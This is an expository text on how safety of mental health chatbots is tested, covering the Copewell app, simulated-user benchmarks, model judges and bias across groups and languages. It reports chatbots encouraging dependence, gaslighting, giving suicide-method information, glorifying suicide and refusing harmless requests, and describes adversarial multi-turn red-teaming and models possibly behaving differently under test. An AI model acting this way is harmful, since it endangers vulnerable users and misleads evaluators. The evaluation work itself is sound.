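In *Copewell*, Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng (2026) describe a wellness app that they are developing as a commercial product. The app estimates the user's state from the user's own reports (weighted 40%), body data such as sleep and heart rate (35%), and context from the user's calendar (25%). It then places that state on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from low to high energy. Each of the four combinations has its own AI agent with a distinct manner. An anxious user (unpleasant, high energy) goes to a Stabilising Agent, which calms and grounds them, while someone in low spirits goes to a Motivator, which encourages gentle activity. A Facilitator and a Reflector serve people who feel energetic or content.

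A fifth agent, the Ethics Supervisor, monitors all conversations. It flags replies that make clinical claims, steers users away from diagnosis and looks for signs of suicide or self-harm. If it finds such signs, it overrides the other agents and sends a crisis reply with fixed elements instead of one written by a language model. The reply acknowledges what the person said and then gives local resources from a directory covering more than 50 countries. If the software can't infer the country, it asks the user. Standing instructions also forbid the agents to present themselves as licensed professionals or describe a conversation as therapy.

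The fixed reply is the strongest part of the design because it uses a script when an unforeseen sentence could do the most harm and leaves the rest to the language model. The supervisor gives weaker protection, because the fixed reply appears only if the supervisor recognises the crisis. If the supervisor runs on the same kind of model as the agents it checks, it may miss the same things they do.

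The team tested the safeguards on 50 cases, 20 involving requests for medical advice and 30 involving crises, and reports that the system handled every high-risk case correctly. With only 30 crisis cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. The results also seem inconsistent, because the team reports that every escalation was appropriate but also found that the detector over-reacted to frustrated exaggeration, such as remarks about a crashed laptop. The system also scored poorly after a crisis, when it kept offering conversation to people it should have sent to an emergency room. Yenikent and colleagues acknowledge that the testing was internal and needs outside validation.

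Copewell's method of assessment raises a question about autonomy that its supervisor does not address. On a scale from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant), suppose a user reports +0.5, but poor sleep and a crowded calendar each count as −0.6. If the app takes a simple weighted average, the result is

0.40 × 0.5 − 0.35 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.16,

and it would treat a person who says they feel fine as someone who feels bad. Yenikent and colleagues see an advantage in this, because people do not always notice or admit that they are struggling. Copewell also analyses vocabulary and sentence length for signals that users may not consciously report. Darcy ruled out reading moods in this way without the user's knowledge, and preferred to ask. Copewell could keep much of the benefit by showing users its estimate and letting them correct it. The weights come from theory, and nobody has yet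 checked whether clinicians would send the same users to the same agents.

The app's creators promise that only the user and the AI system can access sensitive data, that they never use it for training, and that users can delete it by removing their account. They are also developing a Therapist Mode that would show clinicians a client's patterns between sessions, a period that practitioners they consulted had identified as a gap in care. This feature would break the promise about access unless the client agreed to it separately and could withdraw at any time.

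## Tests with simulated conversations

Copewell's developers tested its safeguards on 50 cases of their own. Since 2025, several research groups have published larger tests, most of which use a second language model to play the person seeking help over many turns. Developers can run such a test before release, when a bad reply hurts nobody, and repeat it after every change to the model.

### How clinicians and engineers build a test

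VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) covers only one danger, that a user may be suicidal. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first design from Spring Health, which also piloted its own wellness chatbot. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has three steps.

Clinicians chose a mix of 100 profiles for the simulated users, with 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. A random draw gives each profile other characteristics, such as age, money worries, isolation and readiness to talk about suicidal thoughts. Language models then draft a short biography and opening phrases, which the clinicians check. The profiles don't mention race, and the simulated user never receives the person's name, because language models tend to fall back on stereotypes.

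Next, a language model receives one profile and instructions to write as that person would, then exchanges messages with the chatbot for up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, described their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then told them to match their language to the profile and to leave once they expected nothing more useful from the conversation. Many now leave in apparent frustration, as real users do.

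Finally, a model judge reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover five subjects: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and stayed within the limits of AI. Within each subject, the questions are ordered from the most serious fault to the least, and the first fault found determines the rating. In an early version, the judge received all the criteria at once and returned ratings that nobody could explain. With separate questions, engineers can see which behaviour led to the rating. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's model costs about $220, which even a small start-up could afford.

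### Harms that build up over turns

Testing with single messages is even cheaper, but it can miss problems that develop over a conversation. People often mention suicidal thoughts late and in passing, and a reply that is harmless once can do harm when repeated. If someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot whether the door is really locked, a kind "I'm sure it is" does little damage, but twenty such answers in an evening strengthen the need for reassurance that keeps the disorder going.

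Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop and named their test, SIM-VAIL, after it. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a distorted belief, help with a risky plan or a close bond with the chatbot. They ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. They instructed the simulated user to steer the chatbot towards a failure, and ended each conversation when the chatbot failed or after ten turns.

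The chatbots' replies became more worrying as the conversations went on, fastest with simulated users in mania or psychosis. The simulated users may have caused some of this rise, since they were trying to draw out such replies. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the chatbot's own words contribute. The researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less worrying than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

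Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, used software to search for exchanges that lead a chatbot, acting as a counsellor, into harmful behaviour. The software succeeded in 98% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 and 92% against Llama 3.1 when it could use several turns, compared with 16% and 14.5% when it could not. A company that tested only single messages would have thought both models far safer than they were.

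### Results for general-purpose models

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used VERA-MH to generate 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. By the model judge's ratings, the most common serious fault was failing to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in immediate danger, which the chatbot did in half of the conversations. In 12% it did not name a specific 24-hour crisis service, and in two conversations it gave information about possible methods. Belli and colleagues have since run the test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.

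SIM-VAIL's judge scored how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. The other chatbots tested were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. Because Claude models also played the users and graded the transcripts, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot had scored in the original test. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The chatbots' replies were much less concerning when the simulated users had no mental health vulnerability, so a test with only those users would have missed most of the concerning behaviour.

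*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest comparison. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each a combination of model, standing instructions and reasoning setting. Every configuration conversed with the same 200 simulated users, for up to 20 turns per user. The cases build on accounts from people with lived experience and cover suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes together. Some of the simulated users are in no danger.

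GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, with 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk, with 96.11. Nearly all the models recognised danger and sounded supportive. They differed much more in how well they explored the danger, for example by asking how immediate it was and what had kept the person safe so far. Scores for this averaged 80 and ranged from 22 to 93, which fits the VERA-MH conversations, where models failed to ask.

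K-Bench also tests a common way of building a purpose-built system. In 61 matched pairs, it compares a model told only to be a helpful assistant with the same model told to be a warm source of emotional support. The second instruction improved the risk score in 24 pairs and worsened it in 37, although the average barely changed. Some weak models improved greatly, such as a small IBM model whose score rose from 52 to 70. More computation before each reply didn't help on average either. A start-up therefore can't assume that instructions to act like a counsellor make a model safer, and has to test the exact combination it plans to release.

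*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used existing conversations instead of simulated users. They came from HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of 5,000 invented health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Clinicians identified 610 about mental health, and 20 models each wrote one reply to every one of these. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place, with between 61% and 63% of the available points. In three model families, the newest release scored lower than the one before it, so general progress in AI doesn't guarantee better answers about mental health.

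GPT-5.5 scored nearly 99 on K-Bench and 62 on HealthBench-Psych. The conversations and criteria differ, so neither score means much alone. K-Bench is about danger, whereas only 19 of the 610 HealthBench-Psych conversations are mainly about suicide or self-harm, and the largest group is about mental health around pregnancy and birth. Flathers and colleagues warn against treating their scores as evidence that any model is safe for mental health support.

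MHSafeEval's results require even more careful interpretation. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 4, MiniMax M2.5 and MiMo V2 Flash for seven kinds of harm, including gaslighting (making people doubt their own experience) and encouraging dependence. If a simulated client failed to provoke a harm, the software rewrote the approach and tried again, up to five times. It eventually succeeded in at least 91% of cases with every model.

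These percentages measure how often a determined search finds a failure, not how often ordinary users encounter one. The threshold for success was also low, at a severity of 2 out of 5. One reply at that level reflected a client's false belief that overdoses are not dangerous and asked about it without correcting it. The search can still show developers what kinds of failure are possible. Encouraging dependence was among the easiest to provoke, with the first attempt working at least 86% of the time with every model.

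### Results for companion products

Most of these tests reach a model through its API, the connection that programmers use, rather than through the finished product. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, instead tested products through their public interfaces in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Their test, MIRROR-Eval, uses six characters, ranging from teenagers to an elderly person, written for Singapore's mix of languages. Each character appears at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it.

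The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI personas, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A model judge marked each reply for seven protective behaviours and nine harmful ones, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or replacing human relationships.

The companion products averaged 15.1 harmful marks per conversation, against 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots. One of the Character.AI personas, "Bully Cheerleader", was chosen as a hostile example, but this doesn't explain the gap, because even the best companion configuration averaged 12. Grok 4.3 also averaged 12. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, although nearly half of the conversations with each contained at least one harmful mark. When users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, and most needed to be directed to human help, the companion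 products more often glorified suicide or helped users towards it.

None of these papers includes GPT-6, which OpenAI was already offering in October 2026. Vowels and colleagues add new models to their public leaderboard. A printed ranking soon describes models that many people no longer use, but the test remains useful because developers can rerun it.

### Which of the four principles the tests score

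Most of these tests say a good deal about safety, which is one part of well-being, and little about the other three principles.

| Test | Autonomy | Well-being | Inclusiveness | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Partly: encouraging reliance on AI over people | Safety when a user may be suicidal | No | Partly: reminders that the user is talking to an AI with limits |
| SIM-VAIL | Partly: inviting dependence | Harmful replies and therapeutic quality | No | No |
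| K-Bench | Yes, combined with role boundaries | Handling of risk and quality of support | Partly: cultural competence | Partly: clarity about the AI's role and limits |
| MHSafeEval | Partly: dependence and gaslighting | Harmful replies | No | No |
| HealthBench-Psych | No separate score | Quality of one reply | No separate score | No separate score |
| MIRROR-Eval | Partly: displacing human relationships | Harmful and protective replies in a crisis | No | No |
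| FAITA-MH | Yes: user agency | Partly: crisis management | Yes: equity and inclusivity | Yes: transparency |

K-Bench is the only conversation test with a score named after autonomy. The score also covers keeping to a proper role and suggesting further help in proportion to the need. It averaged 99.4, and no configuration scored below 90. Either nearly every model respects users' agency or the questions are too easy to reveal when one doesn't. Outsiders can't tell which because the questions are secret. The score for cultural competence is similarly high, but Vowels and colleagues give no breakdown by ethnicity or other characteristics, so checking whether a chatbot serves different groups equally well takes a separate comparison.

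Autonomy and intelligibility are also inherently hard to test with simulated users. A transcript can show a chatbot putting pressure on someone, but a language model playing Ruth has no decision of its own to make, so the test can't show whether the real Ruth would have given in. A transcript can also show that the chatbot called itself an AI, but not whether a tired and frightened person would have taken this in. And because each conversation starts afresh, these tests can't track the habit Ruth may have formed over three weeks of nightly use.

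VERA-MH's judge reads only the text of the replies and ignores buttons, pop-ups and any alert that goes to a human. An app that messaged Ruth's sister against her wishes would therefore get the same rating as one that kept her secret, if their replies were the same. VERA-MH can show whether an app asks Ruth the right questions, but it doesn't assess the hardest decision in her case, which is whether to contact her sister.

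FAITA-MH, presented in Golden and Aboujaoude's *Framework for AI Tool Assessment in Mental Health*, assesses the whole product. It is a scale that gives a tool points under set headings. For example, a tool can earn up to two points for its stated goal, but gets both only if the goal is specific. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* lists FAITA-MH's six dimensions as credibility, user experience, user agency, equity and inclusivity, transparency, and crisis management.

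The scale builds on One Mind PsyberGuide, a non-profit project that rated mental health apps until its funding ran out. *Describing the Framework for AI Tool Assessment in Mental Health* applies the scale to a generative AI product for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The scale covers autonomy, inclusiveness and intelligibility by name, which no conversation test here does. But a tool can earn points for clear policies and good features and still write something harmful in the fifteenth turn of a conversation. A developer would learn more from using both methods than from using either one, although they give no common score. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, also by the scale's developers, describes the many frameworks in the field as a patchwork.

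### How well model judges agree with people

A model judge can grade thousands of transcripts overnight, but its grades are useful only if they match those of competent people. To check this, several teams had clinicians or other trained raters grade the same material. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, did so for single replies to users with delusions or hallucinations.

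| Study | Measure | Judge and human raters | Human raters with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Vowels and colleagues | Identical answers | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Reese and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.80 |

Alpha and kappa are 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. Percentage agreement makes no allowance for chance, so it can be high just because nearly every answer is the same. The judge matched the clinicians every time on clinical judgement, where K-Bench's models averaged 99.8, but a judge that always gave full marks would probably have done nearly as well. Answers vary more on how urgent a suicide risk was, and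 there the judge matched the clinicians 77.5% of the time, while the clinicians matched one another only 65.7% of the time.

Except in the psychosis study, the judges agreed with the human raters about as well as those raters agreed with one another. That is good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but it is less reassuring when the raters disagree widely. When clinicians disagreed in Bentley and colleagues' study, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst. The judges in that study also caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians' consensus rated as potentially very harmful. A developer who relies on such a judge will undercount serious failures unless false alarms make up the difference.

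Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve this. Reese and colleagues took a majority vote of three models and got a kappa of 0.74, no better than the 0.75 of the best model alone. Flathers and colleagues found that three judges from different companies put the 20 models in almost the same order, although some marked more strictly than others. This agreement makes the ranking more trustworthy, but models trained on similar text can miss the same problems.

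Clinicians could dispute some of the choices in the criteria. Reese and colleagues' criteria penalize a reply for endorsing a delusion, but also for questioning it or offering any practical advice. In MIRROR-Eval, two of the six experts who checked the definitions disagreed with the one for "substituting professional care", and the team revised its criteria after their feedback. The experts' approval of the other definitions doesn't show how accurately the judge applied them to real transcripts.

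### How lifelike the simulated users are

Simulated patients tend to recover too fast. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared language models playing depressed patients with human conversations about depression. More than 40% of the people were still describing their problem in a repetitive, stuck way after 16 turns, while most simulated patients had moved on by about the third turn. The simulated patients also wrote longer messages, used a wider vocabulary and resembled one another more. Twenty mental health professionals largely agreed with the paper's ranking of the simulators (kappa 0.82). The human conversations were partly acted and the simulators were made for training counsellors, so the simulated patients in this section's tests may not have all of these faults.

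A simulated user who cheers up after three replies makes a chatbot look more helpful than it is and leaves less time for failures to appear. SIM-VAIL's instruction to provoke failures partly protects against this. Its clinicians rated the conversations 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and judged only 1% clearly artificial.

The clinicians who rated VERA-MH were less convinced. They typically rated the simulated users' way of communicating 3 out of 5, and some found it repetitive. The users' openness about suicide matched their profiles in only 36.5% of ratings. When the clinicians' rating of a user's risk differed from the profile, it was usually lower. The test may therefore include too few users who are in serious danger but only hint at it, the people a chatbot is most likely to miss. The profiles also reflect life in the United States, and the test exists only in English.

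For K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users' language with 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore supports the realism of simulated users in ordinary distress, but doesn't show whether those in danger sound like real people in danger. This gap will be hard to close because researchers can't deliberately expose people in crisis to an untested chatbot. They could partly address it by applying VERA-MH's judge to real conversations, which its design allows, provided that the people who wrote them have agreed.

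### Recognising the test and training for it

Test results would be misleading if a chatbot behaved better in tests than in use. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot identified the exchange as an automated audit. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can behave differently in conversations that look artificial even if none of its replies mention a test.

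Developers can also train a model on the test itself, by accident or on purpose. VERA-MH's code, profiles and criteria are public, so anyone can inspect them and suggest improvements. Each run produces new conversations, which prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a company could still tune its model to the same 100 profiles. It could also run the test several times and publish the best result. Belli and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that no independent party checks reported scores.

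Vowels and colleagues, by contrast, keep K-Bench's patient instructions, transcripts and detailed scoring guide secret. This makes it harder to train for the test, but outsiders have to trust the people who run it. One of the two lead researchers is chief technology officer of Kivira Health, which paid for the platform. Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, also has a chatbot. Both connections are good reasons to have someone without a product run the test, though neither shows that the results are wrong. A sensible compromise would be to publish the criteria and some sample conversations, and let an independent body write new profiles for each round.

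### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose a chatbot completes 90 independent conversations without a serious failure. As with the 300 test goodbyes, the result could be partly luck. If the chatbot fails in a share *p* of all such conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in 90 is (1 − *p*)^90. Setting this chance at 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 0.033.

At 95% confidence, the result rules out failure rates above about 3.3%, but not lower ones. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of conversations. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 1.2 million people a week express a suicidal plan or intent to ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation, a 3.3% failure rate would mean about 40,000 failures a week.

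An imperfect judge weakens the result further. If the judge detects only 80% of serious failures, the 90 clean transcripts are compatible with a true rate of 3.3% ÷ 0.8, or about 4.1%.

Bentley and colleagues generated 90 conversations, some of which contained failures. Even without failures, they would have been too few to support the first figure. Each of the three chatbots had only 30 conversations, and 30 conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, as with Copewell's 30 crisis cases. Each set of 30 came from only ten profiles, each played by three different models. If a chatbot always handled a given profile the same way, there would in effect be ten independent conversations, and the limit would rise to 26%.

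Belli and colleagues now recommend two conversations with each of their 100 profiles. Excluding the users who are in no danger leaves 180 conversations. If these were all independent, a perfect result would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.7%, but that limit would apply only to the kinds of people the clinicians thought to include.

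## Comparisons across groups and languages

An overall failure rate can hide a group that a chatbot serves badly. A chatbot that fails in 1.7% of conversations might fail everyone equally often, or it might fail 1% of the time for 95% of its users and 15% of the time for the other 5%. A tester has to compare groups to tell which is true, and the simplest way is a paired test.

### How a paired test works

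The tester takes one message and writes a second version that differs only in a cue to who wrote it. Ruth's message about suicide could use a different first name, be written in a regional dialect or in Spanish, or mention that she is 70, deaf or living with schizophrenia. The tester sends each version in a fresh conversation and has clinicians or a model judge score the replies, ideally without showing them which version each reply answers. A language model's replies to identical messages vary, so the tester needs many messages or repetitions. Because only the cue changed, the tester can attribute a difference in scores to it if the difference is larger than chance would explain.

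*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of prompts whose versions differed in wording and typing errors as well as in the person's race and gender. One 60-year-old military recruit was "young" in some versions and "elderly" in others, depending on race and gender. The unfinished article "a(n)" appeared in 27% of the prompts about men and 47% of those about non-binary people. A model that treated these people differently might have been reacting to the wording or the errors rather than to race or gender.

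The result of a bias test also depends on how the test signals the user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking three models, including GPT-5.2, for health, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race by a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain label such as "User is a Black male", and measured how far each cue shifted the answers. When they used the same kind of cue for Black and White users, the two sets of shifts were almost identical (correlation 0.98). When they signalled the same race in different ways, the correlation was only about 0.66. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some cues and disadvantage them with others. A tester who used only names would usually have found little or no bias. None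 of the prompts asked for emotional support, but a company testing Ruth's app would be unwise to rely on a single cue.

Even a well-made paired test covers only people who write to the system. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens* reports that people in racial and ethnic minorities are 20 to 50% less likely to start using mental health services, and 40 to 80% more likely to drop out early. An app could give the same answer to both messages in every pair while many people stay away because they distrust it or can't afford it. Changing the name in a message also doesn't capture how the problems people write about may differ between groups.

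### Race and diagnosis

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), an early study of GPT-4, shows how much this last limitation matters. The researchers took 11 Reddit posts asking for mental health advice, from which GPT-4 could guess nothing about the writer. They then added race and gender, either openly ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or through a hint such as a mention of natural hair. Software trained to rate empathy scored the replies. GPT-4's average score ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 across the groups, compared with 0.53 for the unaltered posts. Average scores for crowd workers who answered the same posts varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

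Gabriel and colleagues also compared GPT-4's replies to 878 real posts, sorted by the race that GPT-4 inferred for the writer. Replies to writers it took to be Black scored 2 to 15% lower for empathy than replies to writers it took to be White or whose race it couldn't infer. Replies to writers it took to be Asian scored 5 to 17% lower. The groups' posts differed in subject and wording, so race may not explain the whole gap. But these posts were what people actually wrote, whereas the paired test only attached labels to 11 neutral posts. The two results are compatible if GPT-4 responded more to subject and style than to race itself, but Black users would still get less empathy.

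When Gabriel and colleagues told GPT-4 to take race, gender and age into account, they no longer found a significant difference. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because only 47 of the posts seemed to come from White writers, too few to detect a modest difference. The same instruction did not work reliably with two other models.

People often disclose a diagnosis when they ask for support. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, adapted an American survey on stigma for GPT-4o and four Llama models. They wrote 72 descriptions of a fictitious person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only ordinary troubles, varying details such as race and education. They asked 14 questions about each description, such as whether the model would work closely with the person.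 GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%, even though the instructions included clinical guidance against stigma. No model showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles, and all but one showed more towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression.

A model that gives stigmatizing answers to a survey might still reply kindly to someone who mentions hearing voices, and some survey questions, such as whether a person may marry into the family, are not ones a therapist would be asked about a client. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) looked for stigma in the reasoning that models write before they answer. The team, which works at the online therapy company BetterHelp, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and added bipolar disorder, eating disorders, borderline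 personality disorder and psychosis to the conditions.

The reasoning contained more stigma than the answers did. One model was willing to have a depressed woman marry into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that a person with an untreatable one would be less welcome. When the team told models to act as therapists, their answers became less stigmatising but their reasoning became more so, partly because they treated ordinary worries as symptoms. Claude Opus 4.5 did this least, but it was also the judge that tagged the reasoning. Its tags closely matched a set that people had checked, though another judge would make the comparison between models more convincing. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, and users may never see it. Sankar and colleagues report that neither they nor the earlier researchers found an effect of the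 person's race or gender.

### Languages and the detection of depression

Changing the language affects a model more than changing a name does, because the model learns each language from different text. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) notes clear gaps in performance between English and languages such as Bengali, and attributes them mainly to training data, since good clinical data are common in English but rare in many other languages. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that two widely used models judge stigma and the severity of a person's depression differently in English and Chinese. If a clinic used such a model for screening, two equally depressed people could get different results depending on their language. The study relies partly on translated material, so translation may account for some of the difference.

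*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models' general safety in 12 South Asian languages. Safety judgments on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models refused harmless requests in less common scripts, and others failed to flag unsafe replies. If the 12.8% counts only prompts on which all 12 languages agreed, each language could still match the usual judgment about 84% of the time, assuming the languages vary independently (0.843^12 ≈ 0.13). Even that rate would be far too low for messages about suicide.

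Software that detects depression from writing learns which words go with depression among the people in its training data, so it can miss someone who describes the illness differently, for instance as tiredness and aching. Gabriel and colleagues cite earlier studies that found racial and gender bias in such software. There is little evidence for languages other than English. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) is, by its own account, the first evaluation of current language models on mental health datasets in several languages. It covers the detection of depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai.

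A fair test of a depression detector in Bengali needs posts that Bengali speakers wrote themselves. Researchers could use machine translation to fill the gap without collecting new data, but an American's post translated into Bengali still describes depression as an American would. A detector could do well on thousands of such posts and miss the way people in Dhaka write about despair.

### Equal or adapted treatment

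A paired test counts any difference between replies as a possible fault. Tonneau and colleagues could use this standard because they chose questions whose right answer didn't depend on race or gender. In mental health, the right answer sometimes depends on a person's background. "Talk to your family" may be good advice for one user and dangerous for another whose family would throw them out, so giving both the same advice would not be equitable.

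Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, faced this difficulty when deciding what an unbiased result would look like. They showed GPT-4o first-person descriptions of ADHD symptoms and had it match each one to "women", "men" or "basketball", with "basketball" included to catch meaningless answers. In other trials they used first names. The model generally leaned towards women with the explicit words. With names, its choices ranged from nearly even to close to the proportions in a clinical sample of 2,257 adults with ADHD.

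An even split would ignore any real differences between men and women with ADHD. A model that matched the clinical figures would repeat clinicians' tendency to miss ADHD in women or diagnose it late. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan used the clinical proportions as their standard but acknowledged that researchers dispute them. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms needs it to take those symptoms seriously whatever their gender, and this matters more to them than either standard.

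Adapting replies to a group also risks stereotyping its members. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people in a religious community would welcome a suggestion to speak to a religious leader. A chatbot that suggests this to everyone whose name seems to come from that community will be wrong about 40% of them, including some who suffered for leaving the faith. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study of a sexual health chatbot designed with ethnic minorities in Britain, found a wide range of views among its participants, which a product adapted to "ethnic minorities" as a single group would not reflect.

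It is better to adapt to what people say about themselves. Ruth's app could ask every user in danger whether they want a relative, friend or faith leader involved, and whether there is anyone they do not want involved. Because everyone gets the same question, later replies can differ according to the answers, and a paired test works again: changing only the name should not change the first reply. The app should ask only when the answer would affect what it does next. Some adaptation, such as replying in the user's own language, needs no question.

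Gabriel and colleagues got an improvement by telling GPT-4 to consider race, but they measured empathy with software, and nobody asked Black writers whether the new replies felt understanding or presumptuous. The result is therefore weak evidence for adapting replies to groups. A fairer comparison would have people from each group judge whether the replies were adequate for someone in the writer's position, and then compare the proportions judged adequate.

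### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's replies are adequate for one group and 85% for another. The number of conversations needed from each group to detect this difference is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The gap is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small gap requires a much larger sample.

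| Adequate replies in the two groups | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |

To get 680 conversations from a group that makes up 2% of users, a tester would need a random sample of 34,000. Two genders, three age bands and four languages make 24 combinations, and covering them all at 680 conversations each would take more than 16,000 conversations. If the tester then compared 23 of the combinations with the remaining one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 69%, treating the comparisons as independent. Correcting for this requires even larger samples.

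Researchers often merge small groups. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), which tested replies to people with post-traumatic stress disorder, about two-thirds of the participants were White, so the researchers combined everyone else into one group. Non-White participants gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 an average empathy rating of 3.81, against 3.53 from White participants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Merging preserved statistical power but hid any disagreement between, for example, Black and Asian participants.

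Using paired messages reduces the sample size needed, because both versions share the same content. If 7% of pairs failed only in the second group's version and 2% only in the first's, about 280 pairs would be enough to detect the same five-point gap. Simulated users make large samples easier to collect, but *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), which reports 28,800 assessments with simulated patients, warns that results from explicit identity labels may not hold when identity is only implied. Its personas included transgender men and women but no non-binary people.

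For the smallest groups, a developer can deliberately recruit members and have some of them read the failed conversations one by one, which may reveal a serious fault that would not show up in a percentage. Requiring parental consent may keep some young people out, since a gay teenager, for example, may not want to explain to a parent why they are joining. Figueroa, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing youth co-design of ethical guidelines for AI-powered digital mental health tools*, point to a digital depression study that waived parental consent and had a higher share of young people from sexual, racial and ethnic minorities.

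Regulators will also have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, because this determines how large a study they can reasonably demand. South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, announced in *South Africa, PATH, and Wellcome launch world's first AI framework* (2025) that it would develop rules for evaluating the safety, inclusivity and effectiveness of AI mental health tools before they reach the market.

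### Whether AI brings in people who were missing

The best-known evidence that AI can widen access comes from NHS Talking Therapies, the English public service for anxiety and depression, to which most patients refer themselves. The company Limbic makes a chatbot for local services' websites that collects a patient's details and symptom scores and passes them to the clinicians. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used web forms. It covered about 129,400 referrals, made in the three months before and the three months after each launch. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2024, with these results.

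| Referrals from | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | up 15% | up 6% |
| Asian and Asian British people | up 39% | up 8% |
| Black and Black British people | up 40% | up 4% |
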